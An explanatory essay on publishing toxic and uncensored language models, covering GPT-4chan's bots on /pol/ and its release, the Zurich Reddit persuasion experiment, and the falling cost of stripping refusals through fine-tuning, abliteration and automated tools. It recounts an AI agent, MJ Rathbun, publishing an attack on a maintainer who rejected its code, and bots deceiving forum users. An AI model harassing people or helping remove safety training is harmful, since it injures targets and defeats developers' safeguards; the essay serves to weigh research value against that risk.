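# Publishing toxic language models and the methods for making them: how it helps others build abusive bots, and how that help is weighed against research value

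## What an abusive bot consists of

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces words likely to follow it. Chatbots run on language models, and so do some of the automated accounts that post on social media and message boards. A chatbot or automated account is a *harmful bot* when it insults, threatens, defames, deceives or incites people. A *toxic language model* is a model that someone has trained or altered so that it readily produces hateful, harassing or abusive text. Researchers and hobbyists sometimes publish toxic language models, or the methods, datasets and tools for making them. How much this helps someone who wants a harmful bot depends first on what such a bot needs. The model is only one part, and a bot can do serious damage without a toxic model.

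### How a model learns to write and to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a *weight*, and a small model has a few billion of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes training as a long process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. A model trained on text has to guess the next word, which it does by giving every candidate a probability. The algorithm then calculates a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next word. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights settle at values that keep the total penalty low.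 Nobody enters the rules of grammar or a list of insults by hand. Everything the model can write is implicit in its weights, so anyone who copies the file of weights has a copy of the model.

This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few organisations can afford it. It produces a base model, which imitates the text it was trained on, including the ugly parts. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues gave five early models the opening halves of sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each. When the opening was harmless, OpenAI's GPT-3 still produced at least one toxic continuation half the time.

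*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. It can make a model more or less toxic. Gehman and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-2 on the non-toxic part of a web collection, which reduced the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted attempts from 33% to 9%. Fine-tuning it on the toxic part instead raised that chance to 93%.

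Safety training is mostly fine-tuning. Developers show the model requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals, and usually add a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people prefer and penalizes those they dislike. This shifts the model's weights until a refusal is the most likely continuation of a request for, say, a threatening letter. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) tested developers' tuning of small models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,400 prompts, many chosen for their severity. After tuning, the share of toxic replies fell from 7.8% to 4.1% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.6% to 0.6% for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

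Further fine-tuning can easily undo this improvement, though. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned another Google model, Gemma-2B, on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, none of them deliberately toxic. Its toxicity rate rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, above the 5.0% of the base model before any such tuning. Llama-2-7B hardly changed after the same fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't occur in every model.

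A model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can train it away. Anyone can do this with an *open-weight model*, because its weights are available to download, run and alter. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also add a separate filter to block harmful requests and replies, but a person with a downloaded copy can leave the filter out.

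An *uncensored model* is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, such as a request for a threatening letter. People easily confuse it with a toxic model, which tends to be abusive without being asked. Uncensored models vary in how toxic they are. Hawkins and colleagues got toxic replies 10% of the time from an uncensored version of Llama-2-7B, but only 0.8% of the time from an uncensored Gemma-2-2B, barely more than from the original.

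### Three kinds of harmful bot

A bot that floods a forum posts so much that it crowds out other people's conversation, without targeting anyone in particular. The standard example is GPT-4chan, a model whose maker let it post on the message board 4chan in 2022.

A bot that targets a named person can do harm with far fewer messages. James Florence, an information technology worker from Massachusetts, harassed more than a dozen women over 16 years. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he programmed at least three chatbots with one victim's name, image and personal details. The bots held sexually explicit conversations with strangers on several platforms and told them how to find her. An earlier release from the same office, *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade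 Long Cyberstalking Campaign* (2025), describes the bots as imitating human conversation by text or voice. The bots did not have to contact the woman themselves because they recruited strangers who would.

A chat character can harm its own user by encouraging hatred or self-harm. Character.ai, whose app lets people create customised chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after a wave of claims that the app had contributed to mental health problems and suicides among teenagers, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Some of the claims come from families who say their children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The bankruptcy filing does not prove these allegations. The alleged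 route to harm is unusual because the user goes to the bot willingly and keeps going back.

### The parts, and who supplies them

Each of these bots uses a language model to write its text. It also has an instruction or persona that directs the model, software that reads incoming messages and posts the replies, one or more accounts that stay active despite moderation, and a choice of targets.

An incident from early 2026 shows these parts in unusual detail. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes rejecting a code contribution to a widely used Python software library. The contributor was an AI agent, a program in which a language model operates other software over many steps. It then published a 1,100-word attack on him under the name MJ Rathbun.

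The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and described a set-up that involved no toxic language model. The persona was a short file of plain English describing an opinionated, stubborn programmer. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the tricks people commonly use to get around safety training. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents, on an isolated virtual machine. The operator gave the agent its own accounts, told it to keep a blog, and switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. After that, the operator supervised it only through replies of five to ten words.

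It is less certain who picked the target. Shambaugh puts 75% on the agent having acted without direction, 20% on the operator having ordered or approved the attack, and 5% on a human posing as an AI. He thinks autonomy most likely because the code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But outsiders cannot verify the operator and have no logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. This is one victim's estimate, though a carefully argued one. If the agent did act without direction, software can now choose the victim too.

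Florence did nearly everything in his campaign himself. He chose women he knew and broke into their accounts for private material. He ran 62 accounts across nearly 30 platforms and hid behind virtual private networks and foreign email providers that ignore American legal process. The campaign began as early as 2008, long before chatbots of this sort existed. The language model added a stand-in that could talk to any number of strangers while he did something else.

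The language model in an abusive bot supplies fluent, varied text that responds to what the other person has just written, at any hour and in any quantity. With agent software around it, the model can also do research and take some of the initiative. It does not supply accounts on a site that bans bots, a home address that nobody has put online, or an audience. Which of these is scarce depends on the bot. Someone flooding a forum is likely to run out of working accounts well before running out of text, whereas a chat character on a popular app does not have to pass as human.

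### What a toxicity score measures

Researchers compare models by how often each one produces abuse. Nobody can read millions of outputs, so they use a toxicity classifier, a second model trained on comments that people have labelled, which scores text from 0 to 1. The Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched the most widely used one, Perspective API, in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. When three of them judged 100 passages by GPT-2, they agreed with the classifier 80% of the time.

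Researchers disagree about what the number means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. The objection is serious because the probability depends on how common toxic comments are. In the balanced collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one. On a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the same score gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32% (assuming that the classifier otherwise behaves as before).

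Perspective API's scores have also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a change log, and Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring Gehman and colleagues' prompts cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements. Hawkins and colleagues used a different classifier, built to detect hate speech against groups, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the older ones.

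Perspective scores a short text without the context of who wrote it, whom it targets or what conversation it belongs to. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) pairs sentences from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, to show why context matters. "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you" both contain the word "queer", but only the second uses it as an insult. The four detectors in the original HateCheck study were right only about 18% to 40% of the time on harmless sentences containing slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed.

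Sabadin and colleagues constructed a still harder pair, in which both messages read "Don't tell your mum about our chats." The message is a grooming tactic when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, and innocent when the child's older sibling sends it about a surprise present. A classifier that sees only the message must give both the same score. Newer systems have not solved the general problem of telling harmful uses from harmless look-alikes. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, including two current guard models (language models built to screen content), in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse at this than an individual native speaker.

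Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of communities that have reclaimed a slur to judge posts containing it. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The sample is very small and comes from networks of AI researchers, but the result suggests that some of these posts have no correct label for a classifier to predict.

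A toxicity score is still a reasonable way to compare two models on the same prompts with the same version of the same classifier, but it is a poor guide to the harm a bot does to people. Florence's chatbots gave out a woman's contact details, which a toxicity score would miss because a street address contains no offensive language. The score also misses the effect of repeated messages, since a stranger's hundredth message scores no higher than the first.

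### Training, deploying and publishing

Training a toxic language model does not in itself expose anyone to it. Gehman and colleagues made their toxic version of GPT-2 as a point of comparison, and measured it with a list of prompts and a classifier. Deploying a model means having it interact with people, as a posting account or a chat character. Publishing gives other people the means to do so. They may get a *recipe*, which is information from which they can reproduce a model (a method, a dataset, training code or a tool), or the *trained artefact*, which is the finished model as a file of weights.

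The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes between deploying a system and releasing a model, and it counts both downloadable weights and access through a company's interface as types of release. A company can cut off a customer who uses a model through its interface, but not someone who has downloaded the weights.

People can train, deploy or publish a model without doing the others. Florence deployed chatbots but published no model. A laboratory can train a toxic model and describe the method in a paper without releasing or deploying the model. The maker of GPT-4chan trained, deployed and published the model.

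A deployment lasts as long as its operator keeps it running. The operator of MJ Rathbun left the agent on for six days after the attack appeared; Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, and the account went quiet. Published weights have no single operator who can shut them down, and copies remain even if the author deletes the original. That makes publication the hardest of the three acts to undo. Each person who deploys a copy also separately chooses targets the author has never heard of, so the author is only partly responsible for what follows, and perhaps hardly at all if equally capable models were already available to download. Much of the argument is therefore about *marginal uplift*, the harm that a publication adds to what people could already do without it.

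## GPT-4chan: a toxic model trained, deployed and published

Yannic Kilcher is a machine-learning researcher who explains new AI papers on YouTube. Over about three months in 2022, he trained GPT-4chan, had it post on a message board while posing as ordinary users, and gave away the weights. A person could object to either the posting or the release without objecting to the other, because only the board's users encountered the bots, while the published weights could affect anyone. Much of the anger that followed treated the two as a single offence.

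### The bots on /pol/

4chan is an anonymous forum whose busiest board, /pol/ (short for "politically incorrect"), receives around 150,000 posts a day, many of them racist, antisemitic or misogynistic. According to The Next Web, Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on more than 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of the board, which other researchers had already published as a dataset. He also built the board's thread structure into the system so that the model could write like a user joining a conversation. The training method was not specific to abuse, since GPT-J was still learning to predict the next word, now in posts from /pol/.

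Kilcher called the model "good, in a terrible sense". Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who posted as KCramer in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's download page, tried the public demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. Three of the four results were "off the rails". One contained nothing but a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Cramer guessed from this that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that estimate, though Kilcher never disputed that the model was vile.

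Kilcher began with one bot. It posted through a virtual private network that made it appear to be in the Seychelles, so its posts carried that country's flag. After a day he added nine more, and over the next 24 hours the bots wrote about 15,000 posts, roughly one a minute each and more than a tenth of the board's traffic. He then made some changes and ran the bots for another day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

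Users became suspicious of the first bot within 48 hours, partly because it posted so much and partly because many of its replies were blank. People on /pol/ often reply with only a picture, so the model had learned to leave the text empty, but it could not attach a picture. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that some users suspected a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a team of people. Most did not realise that nine other bots were running. The clearest recorded effect on the board was that users kept accusing one another of being bots even after Kilcher had withdrawn all the bots.

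### What Kilcher published, and how Hugging Face responded

Kilcher released a video about the project on 3 June 2022. According to an essay in The Gradient (2022) by Andrey Kurenkov, a PhD student who had criticised the release on Twitter, Kilcher also put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models. He published code for running the model on a server, a website where anyone could try it, some test results, and a model card (a page of documentation). In the card he warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech. He strongly recommended against deploying it unless its behaviour was well understood and its use was strictly limited in scope, impact and duration.

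He withheld the posting software, which he called "engineering-wise the hard part" in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile*. He also withheld the logs of the bots' exchanges with users, but invited researchers to contact him for them. As Kurenkov points out, he could have handled the weights the same way.

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. The company was still developing gated access, which lets people download a model only after they identify themselves, accept conditions or get approval. Nobody at the company asked him to wait. On the day the video came out, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, publicly pointed out that Hugging Face was hosting the model.

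Hugging Face at first decided to keep the model. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, explained in *Decision to Post* that Kilcher had warned clearly about the model and that the company had disabled the tool for trying it on the page. Delangue also thought researchers could learn from it, since text from places like 4chan already ends up in the training data of larger models. But Delangue called the experiment with the bots "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked, which suggests that their earlier contact had been only about the release.

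Oakden-Rayner objected to unrestricted access to the model but saw nothing wrong with making and testing one, and proposed a remedy from medicine, where researchers who want sensitive data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Other users asked why the weights should stay online while engineers finished the access gate. On 7 June Hugging Face rushed out a first version of the gate and put GPT-4chan behind it. The company then blocked all downloads, as Delangue told Vice for an article now in the AI Incident Database, *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times.

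Kilcher, writing as ykilcher, tried to get the model restored in *Conditions for availability*, a second discussion on the same page. He offered to accept warnings, registration or any other condition, though he was uneasy about a rule against all experiments with people. A Hugging Face employee replied that the company had first tried to agree changes with him. When time ran out, it had to weigh open, reproducible research against the harm of spreading racist, sexist and similar content, and it judged the harm more serious. Hugging Face later made the block indefinite because it could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

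Probably no gate could meet that standard for any model. Kilcher's offer would have looked better under a looser test, such as whether registration would deter most casual abusers. But a gate on Hugging Face could not have done much by then, because several people had already put copies on other sites and shared the links. Hugging Face told Kilcher not to link to those copies from the model's page, but it had no control over them.

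Kurenkov thought it clear that the 1,400 downloads were not by academics who wanted the model for research, but he offers no evidence. The count does not show who downloaded the model or what they did with it. It may include several downloads by the same person, and it leaves out anyone who got a copy elsewhere.

### Was the model "more truthful"?

Citing a test score, Kilcher said in his video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". Delangue included that result among the reasons for continuing to host GPT-4chan.

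The test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), has 817 questions designed to catch models repeating popular misconceptions. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. A model trained to imitate human writing may well answer that you will have seven years of bad luck, because people often write that. Models that imitate human writing better can therefore score worse. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-J, with six billion weights, was 12% less truthful than a related model with 125 million, and no model in the study did significantly better than random guessing.

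In the multiple-choice version that Kilcher reported, each question has one true answer and several false ones. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and counts the most probable as its choice. GPT-4chan scored 0.225. In *Linkpost and discussion AI trained on 4chan becomes hate*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one of the benchmark's creators pointed out that random guessing scores 0.226. The difference is less than one question out of 817. Kilcher's model had beaten GPT-J and GPT-3 only because both had scored below chance.

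Kurenkov's explanation is that fine-tuning on a narrower collection of text made the model forget some of the misconceptions it had picked up, so that its choices became more random. Suppose that a model scores *s* before fine-tuning, and that afterwards it picks at random on a fraction *f* of the questions and does as well as before on the rest. Its new score is

(1 − *f*) × *s* + *f* × 0.226,

which is higher than *s* whenever *s* is below 0.226. A model that started at 0.20 and became random on half the questions would rise to 0.213 without having learned a single true fact. Kurenkov expected that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would raise its score further still. He did not run that experiment, and nobody showed which misconceptions GPT-4chan had lost. But a score no better than guessing can't be evidence of truthfulness, whether or not his explanation is right.

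GPT-4chan also did better than GPT-J and GPT-3 when it had to write its own answers, which guessing does not explain. The result may instead reflect how truthfulness is defined. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, as does a true but irrelevant remark. They knew this would reward evasion, so they scored informativeness separately. The best model in their paper gave truthful answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. A model that responds to a health question with irrelevant abuse may score well on truthfulness alone. Kurenkov adds that the automatic judge, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to rate answers, had probably been trained on little text resembling /pol/ posts, so its ratings of GPT-4chan may be unreliable.

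The score still supports a more modest claim, that the benchmark could mislead. Annette Vee, who studies writing and computing, thinks the score is compelling evidence of the test's poor validity and counts it as a legitimate contribution to research, though she is otherwise critical of the release (Vee (2022), *Automated Trolling*). Kurenkov knew of no place where Kilcher had presented the result this way, but The Next Web and Mellor both report that Kilcher had raised the possibility himself.

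Later critics found another weakness in the multiple-choice questions without using a toxic model. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question, because the false answers often resembled one another. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer (*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*). They found that models performed much the same on both versions, so the flaw had probably not distorted earlier results by much. They also report that the most capable models now tend to score highest, the reverse of the pattern in 2021.

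### Kilcher's defence and the statement against him

Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the bots were "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said that he had limited how long they ran and how much they posted, and that their posts were milder than most of what people find on /pol/, where users expect both bots and foul language. He thought the published model was unsuitable for targeted campaigns because it was hard to get it to generate text about a chosen target. He also challenged his critics to name a concrete harm that people could not have caused with other free tools. This argument about marginal uplift applies more to the published model than to the bots.

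Kilcher issued that challenge within three days of releasing the model, when a lack of documented harm meant very little. Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it before objecting. Kurenkov compared Kilcher to someone who publishes a kit for spreading malware and says a few days later that it has done no harm.

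Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, argued that the bots had amplified 4chan's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody over the edge. Kurenkov thought the effect might be small but was not negligible. Kilcher said that nobody had been hurt. None of the three had measurements. Kilcher was surely right that a few days of extra posts changed the tone of /pol/ very little, but it is unknown whether they affected any particular reader.

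Kilcher had a good deal of public support. According to Kurenkov, users of the technology forum Hacker News and of Reddit's machine-learning section were generally positive, while commenters on Hugging Face and LessWrong were mostly critical. Some supporters argued that the project would make people aware of what such models can do. Others worried that safety campaigners would bully independent researchers into silence. After the exchange with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages. Kilcher condemned these messages, which were the most concrete abuse in the affair and seem to have come from people rather than bots.

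Kilcher's own view was less settled than his tweets suggested. Kurenkov found from messages on Kilcher's public Discord server that Kilcher had at first meant to write a paper on whether 4chan users could tell the bots from people, but dropped the idea. Kurenkov saw no written discussion of possible harm there. When The Verge asked Kilcher for self-criticism, he said he would mostly criticise the decision to start the project, since he could have spent the time on something with a more positive outcome for the community.

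On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher. Liang and Reich objected that Kilcher had deceptively posted more than 30,000 hateful comments, without disclosing that a bot wrote them, on a board linked to white-supremacist violence. They acknowledged that AI researchers had no agreed norms for releasing or deploying such models, but thought this case was clear enough to condemn.

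The signatories also allowed that there could be a reasonable case for training a language model on toxic speech, for instance to detect or understand toxicity. Some of them had done closely related work. Antonis Papasavva was the lead author of the paper that released the /pol/ posts Kilcher used, and Suchin Gururangan helped make the toxic version of GPT-2 for *RealToxicityPrompts*. They would have had little reason to sign a statement that opposed toxic data or toxic models in themselves.

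Vee describes the statement as a censure of the model's release, but Liang and Reich criticized its deployment. They did not say whether Kilcher should have published the weights, or on what terms. Vee asks who "the AI community" they spoke for might be. The signatories mostly worked at universities and technology companies, whereas Kilcher had worked outside any institution and used freely available parts, as thousands of other enthusiasts could. Such a statement can damage a researcher's reputation among colleagues, but it has much less effect on someone who doesn't regard the signatories as colleagues.

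### The University of Zurich's undisclosed comments

Three years later, researchers at the University of Zurich deceived the users of another forum without releasing a toxic model. On r/changemyview, a section of Reddit with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments there to test whether AI could change people's minds. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that they reviewed the comments before posting them but told neither the users nor the moderators. They posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. In some comments, the bots posed as rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, and Black opponents of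 the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to disclose it, and told their users in late April 2025. Their post called it "an unauthorized experiment", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They asked the university for an apology and wanted the research to go unpublished, according to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language researchers should talk to the press. They had, however, helped more than a dozen earlier research teams, and they had no objection to OpenAI's test on an offline archive of the forum, as Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports.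 An archive lets researchers compare a model's arguments with real ones without deceiving anybody.

A faculty ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024 as one of four studies, and it was the only one to use AI bots, according to Swissinfo. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging", but that its advice was not legally binding. The university later stood by its approval but confirmed that the principal investigator had received a warning. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* explains that the university judged the harm minor, considered the findings important, and did not require the researchers to withhold them. The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, but decided not to publish. Reddit banned their accounts and announced formal legal demands. Retraction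 Watch reports that the ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly in future and coordinate with the communities beforehand.

Oakden-Rayner had written that Kilcher's experiment "would never pass a human research #ethics board". That may be true of an experiment that posts hate speech where teenagers can read it, but formal review did not prevent the Zurich study, which also involved deception, over months and on painful subjects. Kilcher worked on his own and had no committee to consult, yet users of both forums had the same complaint, that somebody had experimented on them without asking.

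That complaint would stand even if every comment had been courteous and nobody else could download the model. Its remedies include asking for consent, consulting the moderators and working from an archive. These would have made no difference to someone who downloaded GPT-4chan's weights and never took part in an experiment.

If Kilcher had uploaded the weights and never run a bot, nobody on /pol/ would have had grounds to complain of deception, but Hugging Face would still have had to decide whether to host the file. The worry about publishing GPT-4chan was what people could do with the model once they had downloaded it. The Zurich moderators also worried about publication, but because they feared that publishing the findings would encourage others to run unethical experiments on online communities.

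## What a method, a dataset, a tool and a finished model each give away

Kilcher released a finished model, code for running it and a website where anyone could try it. He had made the model from GPT-J and a collection of posts from /pol/, both of which other people had released. Each of these releases saves a would-be bot-maker different work, so each helps a different group of people.

People can publish six things about a toxic or uncensored model: an announcement that something works, a description of the method, a dataset, code or an automatic tool, the finished weights, and a hosted demo (a website that runs the model for visitors).

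| What someone publishes | Work it saves | What a user still needs to get abusive text | Whom it newly reaches | Can the author take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News that something works | Finding out whether the idea is worth trying | A method, data, skill and computing | Specialists who doubted the idea or never had it | No |
| Description of the method | Much of the trial and error | Data, programming skill and computing | People who already know how to train or edit models | No |
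| Dataset | Collecting and cleaning examples | Training skill and computing | People who can train a model but lack the text | Only from people who have no copy yet |
| Code or automatic tool | Understanding and programming the method | An open-weight model and a suitable computer | Hobbyists | Only from people who have no copy yet |
| Finished weights | All the training | A computer that can run the model | Anyone who can install a chat program | Only from people who have no copy yet |
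| Hosted demo | Running the model | A web browser | Almost anyone | Yes, apart from text that visitors have saved |

Whichever of the six is available, a bot-maker usually still has to find posting software, accounts and targets.

Of the things people can keep, finished weights save the most work, but they become outdated. GPT-4chan has six billion weights and was trained on posts from 2019 or earlier. A good tool may well work on open-weight models that come out next year.

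### News and descriptions

The news that something works, without the means to do it, helps others most when it is surprising, because they learn that an idea they had dismissed is worth their time. Kilcher's video gave away little of this kind, since Gehman and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that fine-tuning a model on toxic text makes it toxic, and few people would have guessed otherwise. The more useful news was probably that ten bots running on a free model could write a tenth of a busy board's posts for a day without most users realising how many bots there were.

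In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* Their finding led to a shortcut, now called *abliteration*, in which someone edits the weights directly instead of training the model further. The paper was basic research into how models work, but some readers with the right skills turned it into code. Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

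A description of a method helps more when it is more detailed. An engineer learns almost nothing from reading that fine-tuning on abusive posts works, but the exact data mixture and training settings might save them weeks of failed attempts.

Researchers can also announce a model without releasing it. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model and its training data, fearing that people would use the model to impersonate others, write misleading news stories and automate spam or abuse. OpenAI released the full model later, as Vee points out. Until then, outsiders knew that such a model was possible but needed skill and money to build their own.

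### The /pol/ dataset

The posts Kilcher used came from a dataset released with *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020). It contains 134.5 million posts from about 3.3 million threads, covering June 2016 to November 2019, and the team believed it was the largest public collection from 4chan. The site permanently deletes old threads, so many of the posts were otherwise unavailable. The team also scored the posts for toxicity and labelled the people, places and organisations mentioned in them.

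Earlier collections were closed or available only on request, and Papasavva and colleagues thought that gathering such data was a considerable hurdle for other researchers. They made theirs free to download so that more people could study 4chan and its influence on the rest of the web, but this also means that anyone else can get the data without having to collect it.

The dataset saved Kilcher only the work of writing collection software and a few weeks of waiting. The board had roughly 150,000 posts a day in 2022, so a month of collecting would have produced 4.5 million, probably plenty for fine-tuning a model the size of GPT-J. Collecting all 134.5 million posts at that rate would have taken about two and a half years, but nobody needs that many to make a model abusive. He still had to know how to train a model and find the computing power to do it.

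The ethics discussion in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* covers the risk of identifying anonymous posters and 4chan's terms of service, but not the possibility that somebody might train a model to write like the posters. That omission was fairly common in early 2020, though OpenAI had raised its worries about GPT-2 a year earlier.

Zannettou, like Papasavva, later signed the statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. He signed as an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology. He had moved there from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, according to TU Delft's *Dr. S. (Savvas) Zannettou*.

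Vee asks whether the people who supplied the parts for Kilcher's project share the blame, but leaves the question open. She lists the anonymous posters, the researchers who collected the posts, OpenAI for developing powerful language models, and Hugging Face for making them easy to share. She adds that the researchers had hoped their dataset would assist research on 4chan, and that Kilcher's project arguably fulfilled that hope. The researchers seem less responsible than Kilcher, because their dataset had many other uses and could not generate text unless someone chose to train a model on it.

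Kilcher also depended on open weights. He started from GPT-J, which nobody could ban him from using. Kathryn Cramer, one of the critics on the model's download page, argued on Twitter that he had used GPT-J as a workaround because OpenAI would have banned him for trying the same thing with GPT-3.

### The falling cost of removing refusals

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a survey of altered open-weight models, cites two older estimates. One team, using 2024 technology, spent less than $200 to strip most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights. Another used 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to get Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, to comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

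Money had therefore stopped being much of an obstacle by 2024. Since then, the main change has been a drop in the skill required. Free tools now automate the whole job, sometimes in a few minutes, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May of that year. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this was once work for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Schwartz's company sells safety testing, and his account of the past is hard to reconcile with the hour on a consumer graphics card, though what he says about the present fits the rest of NPR's reporting.

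A cheap laptop does limit which models a person can use. A model with *N* billion weights, each stored in *b* bits, takes up roughly

*N* × *b* / 8 gigabytes.

The most common model size in Sokhansanj's survey was 8.1 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, such a model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which just fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each cuts this to about 4 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. Sokhansanj notes that compressed models of this size can run on phones. A model with 70 billion weights still needs 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is more memory than a $400 laptop is likely to have.

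All these estimates are for removing refusals from a model that somebody else has already paid to train. They don't cover making a model that is abusive unprompted, but someone who wants to harass a particular person may not need that kind of model. Kilcher said it was hard to get GPT-4chan to write about a chosen target, whereas an uncensored model made from an ordinary chatbot still follows instructions.

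Developers can delete these tools after publishing them, but they generally don't regret publishing them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular one, told NPR that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and objected to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable. He is working to keep his tool available even if sites like Hugging Face take down the models people make with it.

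### Finished weights and demos

Vee wrote in 2022 that anyone with "a little technical knowledge" could download GPT-4chan and generate more text like its output. She thought that training a model was not hard either, and that it required less knowledge every day. Both points have held up well. To run GPT-4chan, people had to download a large file and know how to load it with code. By September 2025, more than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's survey included files in a format designed for ordinary computers, which free, ready-made software can open.

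People download models that others have altered, even though a tool can remove a model's refusals in minutes, because downloading takes even less effort and other users have often tried the model already. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering altered models to everyone without restriction. Unrestricted access adds casual users, who would use an uncensored model if they could easily download one but wouldn't make their own. Nobody has measured how many of them there are, or how many would go on to abuse anyone.

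A hosted demo reaches even more people, because they don't need a suitable computer or have to install anything. It is also by far the easiest to withdraw. The operator can record what visitors type, limit how much they generate, or switch the demo off, as Hugging Face did with the one on GPT-4chan's page. A demo can power a bot only if it accepts automated requests, and even then the operator can block the bot.

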